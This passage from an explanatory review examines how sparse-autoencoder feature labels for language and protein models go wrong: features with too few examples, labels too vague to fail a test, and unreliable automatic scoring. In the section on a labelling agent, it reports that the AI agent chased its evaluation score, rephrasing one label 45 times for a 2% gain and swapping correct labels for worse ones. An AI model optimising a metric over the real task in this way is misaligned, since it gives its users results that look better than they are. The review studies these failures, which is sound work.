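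The feature may be noise. Repeating the matching on an untrained dictionary gives an estimate of how often matches occur by chance. *RumiFold* did this and matched 1.1% of the features, compared with 13.7% for the trained dictionary, so about one match in twelve could be due to chance. Simon and Zou scrambled ESM-2's weights and trained new dictionaries on the scrambled model. These dictionaries had no features for Swiss-Prot concepts but hundreds for single amino acids, so a glycine feature is poor evidence of what the model has learned about biology.

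Neither control can show whether a particular unmatched feature is noise. Researchers can check whether a second dictionary, trained from a different random start, contains the same feature. A close match suggests that the feature is not noise, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is. Jedryszek and Crook found only weak counterparts in other dictionaries for their four zinc features and a feature for part of an enzyme's active site, although the annotations supported all five.

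Alternatively, the database may have a gap. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main catalogue of short functional motifs in eukaryotes (organisms such as plants, animals and fungi) had only about 350 entries in 2025, because confirming a motif takes a lot of laboratory work. Annotations may also be missing from individual proteins. Simon and Zou describe a feature for the Nudix box, a short metal-binding motif. Every protein that activated it strongly had the Swiss-Prot annotation except one, and InterPro listed a Nudix motif for that protein too. Checking a second database can settle such cases quickly. Feature 9047 is harder to check, because most of the proteins that activate it have no annotated binding sites. In one protein with annotated sites, they are right next to the positions where the feature is active. Simon and Zou suggest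 that the other proteins have binding sites in the same place, but say this needs further work to confirm.

Finally, the feature may respond to a biological pattern that nobody has described. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, looked for candidates by training simple classifiers on the features of a larger ESM-2 model. One classifier predicted where in the cell a protein ends up. It relied heavily on features for nuclear localization signals, known sequences that direct a protein to the nucleus. If biologists had not known about these signals, the classifier would have given them a good hypothesis to test.

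Another feature, L28/3154, helped predict that a protein sits in a membrane. It is mostly active on runs of the amino acid alanine, and Adams and colleagues could not say why these would matter. They suggest that the cause could be a bias in the training data, a limitation of the autoencoder or of ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. An explainer could easily and accurately label this feature "runs of alanine", but the label would not explain why the feature helps predict membrane location.

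A feature's usefulness for prediction does not answer that question. In the same study, a feature for the beginning of a protein helped to predict which regions have no fixed structure, but only because many proteins have such a region at the start. Changing the protein gives stronger evidence. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. Proteins lost more function when a mutation weakened a feature at more positions. That study used features with known labels, but researchers could run the same comparison on an unmatched feature. If the mutations that weaken it also damage the protein, the feature probably reflects something real and is worth investigating.

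### Reference data for text models

The protein studies suggest that text-labelling projects should give the explainer reference data along with the examples. If a text model had a feature for one family of genes, software could search a genome database for each DNA string and add the results to the prompt. Even a short string would often be enough to identify the sequence. There are about 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) possible DNA strings of 20 letters, so a random one has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a genome the size of the human one, about three billion letters. Real genomes contain many repeats, though, so some strings would match in several places. The same approach could work for chemical formulas, legal citations or software function names, which all have public reference lists.

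With reference data, researchers could also test a label one claim at a time. For a feature labelled "Supreme Court citations", the best hard negatives would be citations of other courts. Jedryszek and Crook made a similar comparison between zinc sites and other cysteines and histidines.

Most subjects have no database like Swiss-Prot, in which experts have annotated hundreds of thousands of proteins position by position. Bricken and colleagues could write simple rules for DNA, base64, Arabic and Hebrew, but they say this would be difficult for most of their features, such as those for text about fantasy games. The lack of annotations and rules does little harm for fantasy games, since any capable explainer knows enough about them to write a label. It matters more for text that is both specialised and poorly documented, such as a company's internal abbreviations or the notation of a small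 research field, because the explainer wouldn't know what the text meant or have anywhere to look it up.

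## Features left unlabelled because too few examples are found

Many features never reach the explainer because labelling software skips a feature when it finds too few activating examples. Features for rare languages and unusual encodings are especially likely to go unlabelled for this reason. If the software finds plenty of examples of a feature's common use but none of a rare one, the label will omit the rare use.

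### Dead features and very rare ones

Researchers call a feature dead if it is never active on a large sample of text. Bricken and colleagues studied A/1, the dictionary with the three base64 features, and found that 168 of its 4,096 features were dead on 100 million examples. Another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their interpretability analysis, which covers the other 3,636 features, or 89% of the dictionary.

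The researchers had good reason to leave out the rarest features. When they plotted how often features were active, many dictionaries showed two clusters. In one example, the more common cluster centred on features active on about one token in 100,000, and the rarer cluster on about one in 10 million. The researchers could make sense of nearly all the features in the more common cluster but almost none in the rarer one, which they concluded was probably a by-product of training the autoencoder.

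Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, found something similar in another one-layer model, in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. More than half of his features were in the rare cluster, and their encoder weights were nearly identical. On one input, 95% of these rare features were active at once, which would make no sense if each stood for a different rare language. In a follow-up at Anthropic, Templeton, Batson and Henighan reported that such features took up most of the capacity of very wide autoencoders.

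But a real feature for a rare language would also activate very rarely, so rarity alone can't identify a faulty feature. Bricken and colleagues could usually separate the clusters by also measuring each feature's bias and how closely its encoder and decoder weights aligned. Neither measurement requires activating examples, so a labelling project could use both to decide which of its silent features are worth looking for in other text.

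*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes training changes that left few dead features even in the largest dictionaries tested, including one with 16 million features for GPT-4. So when a feature in a well-trained dictionary seems dead, it is more likely than it was in 2023 that the text sample lacks examples that activate it.

### Minimum numbers of examples

A minimum number of activating passages is hard to avoid, because both writing and testing a label require them. In their experiments, Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 such passages and tested each label on 100 others, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so each feature needed about 140. The sample settings for an early version of Delphi, their software, required at least 200.

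Paulo and colleagues counted how many features of Gemma 2 9B fell below a similar threshold of 200 activations in 10 million tokens. They used two text collections: RedPajama-v2, which is mostly web text, and the Pile, which also has large amounts of source code, scientific papers and chat logs. The shares are averages per layer, and "131k" and "16k" are dictionary sizes.

| Dictionary | Text | Passage length (tokens) | Never active | Active about 200 times or fewer |
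|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | 5% | not reported |
| 131k | the Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | not reported | about 10% |

In the first row, a minimum of 200 examples would leave about 39,000 features per layer without a label. Switching to the Pile, which the researchers considered closer to the dictionary's training data, reduced the share of features that seemed dead from 15% to 1%. About 18,000 features per layer had therefore seemed dead only because of the choice of text. Longer passages also helped, perhaps because some features need several hundred tokens of context before they become active.

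The share of features left unlabelled for lack of examples was three times as large in the larger dictionary as in the smaller one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data. Larger dictionaries are attractive because they have these narrow features, but a labelling run will miss more of them unless it uses more text.

A minimum of 200 activations in 10 million tokens rules out any feature active on less than 0.002% of tokens. That threshold is 20 times higher than the one-in-a-million threshold in the Anthropic study. It would exclude a typical feature from the more common, interpretable cluster described above, which would be active about 100 times in the sample. The GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, 4,000 times as many as this labelling sample, so a feature active 700,000 times during training could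 appear only 175 times in the sample, which is below the minimum.

(Activations and passages are not the same thing. A feature that is active on every token of a base64 string can reach 200 activations in seven passages of 32 tokens, so it could pass a minimum based on tokens and fail one based on passages.)

Current labelling runs use samples of about this size. *Automated Interpretability*, Delphi's guide, recommends at least 10 million tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who used Delphi on a smaller Gemma model, collected activations from 30 million tokens of MiniPile, a small subset of the Pile. For one dictionary on Neuronpedia, the examples come from 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 4.2 million tokens of the Pile. There seems to be no available count of the unlabelled features in Gemma Scope 2, the dictionaries used in the Serbian study.

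Such counts can easily go unreported. As far as one contributor to Delphi knew, the software used to drop dead features without reporting it, and someone had only just proposed a change to log them. The average score doesn't reflect the missing features either, because it covers only those that got a label. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile, although twice as many features had too few examples on RedPajama-v2.

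### A feature for a rare language

A hypothetical case shows how much text an unlucky feature would need. Suppose that a language makes up 0.001% of a corpus and that a feature is active on 1% of the tokens in that language and nowhere else. A run of 30 million tokens contains about 300 tokens of the language, and the feature is active on about three of them. If activations are independent of each other, the chance of at least ten is:

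$$P(X \geq 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-3}\,3^k}{k!} \approx 0.001$$

Suppose a feature fires on one in every 100 tokens of a language that makes up 0.001% of a corpus. A sample of 30 million tokens would contain about three activations on average, so even a lenient minimum of ten examples would exclude the feature about 999 times in 1,000. Reaching 200 activations would take about 2 billion tokens of the corpus, of which only 20,000 would be in the language. If the language made up 1% of the corpus, 30 million tokens would give about 3,000 activations.

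Text in a rare language comes in whole documents, so real activations are not independent. If each such document has 600 tokens, the run contains half of one on average and has a 61% chance of containing none. A single document would give about six activations, and two would give about 12.

| | Activations independent | Activations in documents of 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of activations | 3 | 3 |
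| Chance of none | 5% | 61% |
| Chance of ten or more | 0.1% | about 10% |

Clustering of examples within documents makes it much more likely that the feature has no examples, but also more likely that it has enough. If it does have enough, they would probably come from only one to three documents. If one of these is a football report, the explainer might label a grammatical feature of the language "football results". That label might well score highly, since the test passages would come from the same few documents. Software could guard against this by requiring a minimum number of documents as well as a minimum number of examples.

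The calculation also applies only if the dictionary contains such a feature. Bricken and colleagues suspected that rarer features are harder for an autoencoder to learn because they appear less often in training. The dictionary may have no feature for a language this rare, in which case labelling with more text won't create one.

### Enough examples, but only of the common use

A feature that is active in many languages easily meets the minimum number of examples with English text alone. Suppose a feature responds to month names, and one in 1,000 of the passages that activate it is in a rare language. If the software draws 40 of these passages at random, there is about a 4% chance that any is in that language, so the label will probably leave that language out.

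Scoring would rarely reveal the omission. A set of 100 activating test passages has about a 10% chance of including one in the rare language. If the scorer got that passage wrong, the score on a balanced test of 200 passages would fall by half a percentage point. Drawing only the strongest examples makes the problem worse if the feature activates more weakly in the rare language. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and often look different from the strongest ones.

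Researchers knew before sparse autoencoders that an interpretation can depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences in one dataset that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple idea, but the top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets covering only a narrow range of possible English. They recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets.

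The effect is probably smaller for sparse-autoencoder features, which are less likely than neurons to mix unrelated things. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found it within English alone, and texts in different languages or encodings differ much more. The similar scores on RedPajama-v2 and the Pile don't rule it out, because a narrow label can score well on the corpus that produced it. A direct test would label the same features from each corpus and score each label on the other corpus.

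### Sampling by language, script and encoding

One remedy is stratified sampling, which divides text into groups and takes a fixed amount from each, however rare it is. For labelling, the text could be grouped by language, script and encoding, so that Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters would be sampled separately.

A project needs 20,000 tokens of the relevant language to get 200 activations of the hypothetical feature above. Doing the same for 100 languages takes 2 million tokens, a modest 20% addition to a run of 10 million. Using 300,000 tokens per language, enough for about 3,000 activations each, would add 30 million tokens.

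Labelling the extra features would be cheap too. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their explainer could label a million features for $200. At that price, labelling the 39,000 features below the line in one layer of Gemma 2 9B would cost about $8, and testing the labels by detection would add about $230. Collecting the text and checking that it is in the right language would probably take more effort than running the software.

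Encoded text is easier to obtain than rare-language text, because software can convert any number of ordinary documents into base64 or ROT-13. However, these artificial samples may differ from real ones. Base64 in email, for example, normally has a line break after at most 76 characters, and a feature might depend on those breaks. A good sample would therefore include some encoded text from real files.

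The additional text changes two other parts of the process. Activation density would no longer describe ordinary text, because rare languages would make up too much of the sample. The software can correct this by measuring density separately in each group and weighting the results:

$$d = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

Here *w*ₖ is the share of group *k* in ordinary text and *d*ₖ is the feature's density within that group. For the hypothetical feature, 0.001% times 1% gives an overall density of one token in 10 million. Publishing the density for each group would be more useful than publishing only the total, because it would show that the feature is specific to one language.

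The explainer's prompt, which has room for 40 passages, also can't hold examples from 100 languages. Mixing examples from many languages could produce a vague label, as the wider sample did for Paulo and colleagues' food feature. The software could instead request a label for each group in which the feature is active and then combine the labels, but this would cost more.

The main limit of stratified sampling is that someone must know which groups to include. The groups can be broad. For example, sampling base64 from real files would have found examples for the encoded-ASCII feature without anyone suspecting it existed, because the sample would have included encoded text along with images and keys. But a list of known languages and encodings can't include a code that a model invented during training, or a notation that only a few specialists use.

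Using text close to the dictionary's training data avoids some of this guesswork. The Pile activated thousands of features that did not fire on RedPajama-v2, without anyone having to list the missing kinds of text. But the 1% of features that still did not fire is about 1,300 per layer, and developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data.

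## An audit of fifty labels, and why scores can hide a misreading

Labels can also go wrong when the explainer has plenty of readable examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the first 50 features of a 16,384-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged 19 of the labels (38%) faulty. They took the features in numerical order and did not look for ones that fire on encoded text or rare languages, so the result is a baseline for ordinary features, not an estimate for those. A vague or false label can still score well on the automatic tests meant to catch it, especially when the scorer can't read the text either.

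### Nineteen faulty labels

EleutherAI's Delphi software generated the labels, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared each label with one written by a person. They counted a label as faulty unless it covered most of the feature's activations, took no more than two short sentences, held up against attempts to find exceptions, set clear limits, and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output.

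| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens, with no mention of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the next token | 7 | Feature 11: the feature anticipates words to do with applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings" |

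Fifty features is a small sample, so the share of faulty labels in the whole dictionary could plausibly be from 26% to 52%. The standard was also strict, since a correct label could fail for being long-winded. Only two of the 50 labels were false, so the share of false labels in the whole dictionary is plausibly from 1% to 13%.

One of the false labels described feature 6 as firing on the preposition "on", but the feature fires on television-related nouns. The other described feature 36 as firing on "short substrings", but it fires on tokens that end in "u".

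The "u" feature is the audit's closest case to encoded text. The explainer had to detect single letters inside tokens, though it didn't have to decode anything. A language model receives each token as one unit, so it can't read the letters directly and must have learned the token's spelling. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that current models have trouble finding such patterns from a handful of examples. Decoding base64 or ROT-13 also requires attention to single characters, throughout the whole string. An explainer that found no pattern might also produce the label "short substrings", because nearly every token is a short string.

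### An agent that tests its own labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, also running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with tools similar to those researchers have on Neuronpedia. It could read examples at every activation strength, see which next tokens a feature makes likely, and amplify the feature while the model wrote text. The most useful tool let it write new sentences and check whether the feature fired on them. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video", so the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence rather than videos in general.

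An ordinary explainer can't make this kind of check, because it reads only passages that someone else has picked. The agent corrected the label for the television feature and noticed the paragraph breaks that Delphi's label for feature 20 left out.

Its average scores were no better, though. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 features: Delphi's, the agent's, and those written by human interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and amplify features on Neuronpedia. They used detection, fuzzing and embedding scoring, in which a model turns the label and the passages into vectors to check whether the active passages are closer to the label than the inactive ones.

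| Labels from | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Embedding (%) | Average (%) | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 feature |

The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,400 to $28,000 for the whole dictionary. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for ordinary labelling, the same dictionary would cost about $3 to label, excluding the cost of testing the labels.

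The agent spent some of its effort on raising the score rather than understanding the feature. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times trying to improve the score by 2%. In several others it reached a correct label partway through and replaced it with a worse one. It rarely amplified features, because describing a feature's effect on the output doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score, but seven of the faulty labels in the audit had missed such an effect. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the label with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi.

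### Messy features or a poor scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two explanations for these results. The features may be too messy for any short label to predict them well, or the scorer may penalise careful labels.

They sorted the 27 features by the share of each one's total activation that fell on its most common token, and found that messy features, which fire on many different tokens, were harder to describe, whoever wrote the label. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for the five features where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, compared with 76.7% for the five where no token accounted for as much as a tenth.

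But messy features don't explain why the experts did so much worse than Delphi, because the gap was slightly larger on the cleanest features. The experts scored 70.0% on those and Delphi scored 89.5%, a gap of 19.5 points, compared with 16.7 points on the messiest features.

Some individual labels suggest that the scorer was at fault. For one feature, Delphi's label was just "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Since the expert's label still covers every passage with "so far", a scorer that applied it correctly would lose points only on inactive passages containing one of the added phrases, and random passages rarely do. The expert had listed the active words separately, with "so" or "thus" in one phrase and "to" in another, so the scorer may have looked for "so" and "to" on their own, and both are very common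 in English text.

The expert's label for feature 11 had a different problem. The expert described the feature as anticipating words to do with applications, which is hard to use in a test of whether a given passage activates the feature. This label scored 55% and Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the expert's label the right one.

The embedding scores support the same conclusion. The embedding test doesn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule, and the experts scored within two points of Delphi on it.

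So the scorer probably accounts for most of the experts' deficit, while messy features explain why every method does worse on some features than on others. But nobody has shown independently that the experts' labels are better, which weakens this argument. The experts wrote them to meet the audit's five criteria, and Parkhamchuk and Payne call them better by those same criteria. They did test one low-scoring expert label by hand and found it accurate. A fuller check would be to write new sentences from all three sets of labels and see which set best predicts the feature's activity.

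### How "base64 strings" can score nearly 100%

These were features for readable English. To see how the scores would behave with encoded text, suppose a feature fires only on base64 that encodes ASCII text, like the one Bricken and colleagues found, and its label is "base64 strings". The label is too broad, because it also covers encoded pictures and keys.

If a detection test uses 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, a scorer that always recognises base64 will correctly answer yes to all 50 active passages. If one random passage in 1,000 contains base64, the scorer will also wrongly answer yes to an average of 0.05 of the inactive passages, so its expected score is 99.95%.

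Now replace the random passages with 50 hard negatives, all of them base64 strings that encode random bytes. The scorer answers yes to all 100 passages and is right about half of them, so the same label scores 50%. If only a share *h* of the inactive passages are hard negatives, the detection score (*DS*) is:

$$DS = 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

Even if one inactive passage in ten is a hard negative, the label still scores 95%, and few people would look at it again.

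*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a general check for this fault, the extra labels test. It compares the correct concept with a wider one that covers everything the correct one does and an equal amount that it shouldn't. A sound scoring method should give the wider concept a lower score. Most of the methods tested failed either this test or the opposite one, which uses a concept that leaves out some of what it should cover. The label "base64 strings" would be too wide in this way for a feature that fires only on base64 that encodes text, if half of all base64 strings encoded text.

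Researchers could look for hard negatives among the passages that activate similar features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes such a score. A judge model rates how well a label fits two passages, one from the feature it describes and one from a similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the right passage gets the higher rating. If both passages were base64, the vague label would fit them equally well, so it would score badly.

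The same paper suggests correcting a label's detection score by dividing it by the number of features that share the label. This takes less compute because it requires no further calls to a model. If the three base64 features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary A/1 were all labelled "base64 strings" and each scored 99%, their adjusted scores would be 33%. The correction wouldn't help if only one of the three had a vague label.

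How similar features are chosen also matters. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* picks those most often active on the same texts. A feature for encoded text and a feature for encoded pictures might rarely be active together, so this method could fail to pair them. Comparing the features' directions would be more likely to work, since the three base64 features in A/1 have similar directions.

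### When the scorer can't decode either

Hard negatives are useful only if the scorer can tell them from the active passages. Suppose an explainer writes the correct label, "base64 that encodes ASCII text", but the scorer can only recognise base64, not decode it. The scorer then has to guess whether each string contains text. If it answers yes half the time, it gets 25 of the 50 active passages right and all of the random ones, for a score of 75%. The vague label scores nearly 100% on the same test.

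| Scorer | Label | Random negatives (%) | Hard negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't decode | "base64 strings" | 100 | 50 |
| Can't decode | "base64 that encodes ASCII text" | 75 | 50 |
| Decodes perfectly | "base64 strings" | 100 | 50 |
| Decodes perfectly | "base64 that encodes ASCII text" | 100 | 100 |

The correct label scores higher than the vague one only when the test has hard negatives and the scorer can decode them. A scorer that always guesses yes would at least give the two labels equal scores on random negatives. Surface clues might also help, because encoded text uses a narrower range of characters than encoded random bytes. But a project that writes several labels for each feature and keeps the highest-scoring one, like the script that beat the agent, could easily discard the correct label and publish the vague one.

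A false label can also pass if the explainer and the scorer make the same mistake. Suppose a feature fires on Faroese, and the explainer mistakes the language for Icelandic, a close relative, and labels the feature "Icelandic text". A scorer with the same confusion would accept the Faroese test passages as Icelandic and reject random English ones, so the false label would score close to 100%. A scorer that distinguished the two languages would reject all the passages, and the label would score 50%.

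Using one model as both explainer and scorer makes this more likely, and it is common practice. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B solved hardly any of the ROT-13 problems in CipherBank. A model that misread ROT-13 when explaining a feature would probably misread it in much the same way when scoring the label.

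### A test with hard negatives and two models

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports label scores for dictionaries from eight language models, though it is mainly about how a few extremely large activations distort other measures of a dictionary's quality. For each dictionary, the study used the 100 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions and another 100 chosen at random. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B scored each other's labels, and the test included hard negatives, which were passages that activated a similar feature but not the labelled one.

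Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates an active passage above an inactive one. A perfect scorer gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. With Qwen writing the labels and Mistral scoring them, the random features in the standard dictionaries averaged 0.79 on random passages and 0.68 on hard negatives. With the roles reversed, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68. Hard negatives therefore reduced the labels' advantage over guessing by about 40% in the first setup and 30% in the second.

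Hard negatives also removed one dictionary's apparent advantage. When Qwen wrote the labels, those for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.833 on random passages, compared with 0.753 for GPT-2. On hard negatives, the scores were 0.675 and 0.677. The Gemma labels were better for distinguishing the right passages from unrelated text, but no better for distinguishing them from similar text, which is harder and more useful.

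A low score on hard negatives doesn't prove that a label is bad. Two features can be so alike that no single sentence separates them, and the explainers had to keep to one sentence.

The choice of models also mattered. For GPT-2's most important features, Qwen's labels scored 0.470 when Mistral scored them, slightly worse than guessing, while Mistral's labels scored 0.665 when Qwen scored them. Since both roles changed at once, it is unclear whether Mistral writes better labels or Qwen is better at using them. No model scored its own labels, so we can't tell from the study how much a project gains by using different models to write and score labels. The study's passages came from English Wikipedia articles, which contain very little that needs decoding, so the effect of hard negatives on labels for encoded text remains unmeasured.

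### Good averages from random networks

Researchers often report one average score for a whole dictionary, but a good average is weak evidence that the labels describe anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, on versions with random numbers in place of the trained weights, and on a control that received fresh random noise in place of every token. They then labelled 100 features from each dictionary.

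Fuzzing scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained models, and both were far above the control. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word. Such features are easy to label. For example, one feature in a random network fired on "papers", and the explainer described it correctly.

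Other labels were poor. In a network with random weights, the three strongest examples for one feature all had "Stark" as the active token. The token came from the city of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Llama labeled the feature as nouns for people or things that possess or have authority over something.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few. The average score didn't reveal this difference in kind. Heap and colleagues argue that a good average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, but they don't claim that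 the autoencoders learn nothing from them.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. Its labels averaged 0.88 on a test with 50 active and 50 random passages, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder. This restriction still left a lot of room for learning, because a direction could move up to 37 degrees from its starting point. In a stricter version, fixed random numbers determined which texts activated each feature, and about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

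An average can also hide a large number of unreadable features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored labels from one 65,000-feature dictionary five times with different random choices. The mean was 0.839, and two runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. So the scores of about 4.7% of the features, or some 3,000, could fall from the average to chance level before comparing two runs would reliably show it. Features for encoded text and rare languages could easily be fewer than that, and vague labels like "base64 strings" wouldn't lower the average.

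The repeated runs show that the average is stable, but it could still be wrong. Chanin tested several other measures on artificial data with known features, but couldn't test label scores this way because they need real text.

Scores for single features are much less stable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

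$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random choice of activating examples changed, detection had a value of 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other. Changing the explainer had less effect (0.75 and 0.85). Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed (0.24 and 0.27).

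The average scores barely changed. For the smaller model, mean detection scores were between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four text collections tested, which included general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. The labels' wording also stayed similar when their scores changed, so a researcher couldn't spot the problem by comparing labels.

This makes a feature's score a poor guide to which labels need checking. Someone who re-examined only the lowest-scoring features would be choosing them partly by chance, and would miss the feature labelled "base64 strings" because its score is close to 100%.

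## How to search a feature dictionary for unread features

Scores are a poor guide to which labels need checking, so researchers need another way to narrow the search for features that fire on text the explainer couldn't read. No published method is designed for this. The closest is DECODE, a program experts use to sort features by whether their labels are right and, if not, whether the problem lies in the explainer or the feature. Other tests check a feature without using its label, or check the label and the feature separately. All of these methods need a person or model that can read the activating examples, so the search also needs tools that work without one, such as decoders.

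### Three experts sort one dictionary

Kim and colleagues built DECODE for researchers who want to check a dictionary before relying on it, for instance in a safety audit. They tried it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the program shows 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the activation range. It also shows one label each from the explainers Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for each label.

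The experts work in three stages:

1. They compare pairs of features with similar directions and look for incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily. One expert found a feature for words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another for "state" alone. Both had accurate labels, so the fault was visible only when the expert read the two side by side.
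2. They decide whether the labels fit the examples. If so, the feature is well explained.
3. For the remaining features, they decide what went wrong. "Missed syntax" means that the labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, and "missed context" means that they leave out a topic or tone. Both are faults of the explainer. "Noisy activation" means that the examples have no coherent pattern, which is a fault of the feature.

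Each expert judges a few dozen cases per stage, and a classifier (a program that learns categories from examples) extends those judgements to the rest of the dictionary. The expert first sees typical cases, then those the classifier classifies with the least confidence, and finally those that other classifiers classify differently. Three experts each finished in about two hours. The table gives their totals, with the number of features they judged by hand in brackets.

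| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

All three experts found that roughly half the features were well explained and that most of the others were noisy. They blamed the explainer for a fault in only 5–9% of features. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the sparse autoencoder would help more than improving the explainers' prompts.

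The totals for the smaller categories are much less certain, since expert 2's 1,187 cases of missed syntax come from six judgements. To check the results, one author labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had judged, consulting Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on each. Against these labels, the experts' judgements had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 over the five categories, and the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. Together they scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 of a baseline that used no human judgement.

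The baseline made different mistakes. It identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% as well explained, while the experts identified 67–87%. Human readers therefore caught many faults that the automatic scores had missed. Combining all three experts raised the F1 score to 0.62, but this check covers only features judged by hand, and the other 16,151 still depend on the classifiers.

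DECODE has no category for text that the expert can't read, so a feature for encoded text could easily end up in the wrong one. An expert who sees base64 under the label "base64 strings" might call the feature well explained, while one who doesn't recognise the encoding might see no pattern and call it noisy. Experts can answer "unsure", but the classifier eventually assigns those features to one of the five categories too, using 11 numbers that describe the scores, the explainers' agreement and the activations. None of these numbers shows what the text is.

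Some of the roughly 7,000 noisy features may therefore be unread, and retraining the autoencoder would be the wrong remedy for those. Kim and colleagues don't report how many had examples in encoded text or in languages the experts couldn't read. In the third stage, the experts spent about a minute on each feature. At that pace, one person would need about 120 hours to look at every noisy feature once, and a minute is rarely enough to identify an unfamiliar code.

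### Why three agreeing explainers can all be wrong

DECODE treats agreement between explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, much as social scientists do when several people independently classify the same interviews. The program splits each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates an agreement score:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1}\,W_k$$

*N* is the number of explainers, here three, and *n*ₖ is the number that contributed to group *k*. *W*ₖ is the total weight of the phrases in the group. Each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1 equally, so a long label doesn't count for more than a short one. A phrase that only one explainer uses adds nothing, because *n*ₖ − 1 is zero.

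If all three explainers label the feature for encoded ASCII text "base64 strings", their labels form one group with a weight of 3, and the agreement is 1, the maximum. If one of them instead decodes the examples and writes two phrases, "base64 strings" and "encoded English text", the shared group has a weight of 2.5 and the new phrase adds nothing to the score. The agreement falls to 0.83, which makes the label look less reliable even though that explainer correctly identified what the feature responds to.

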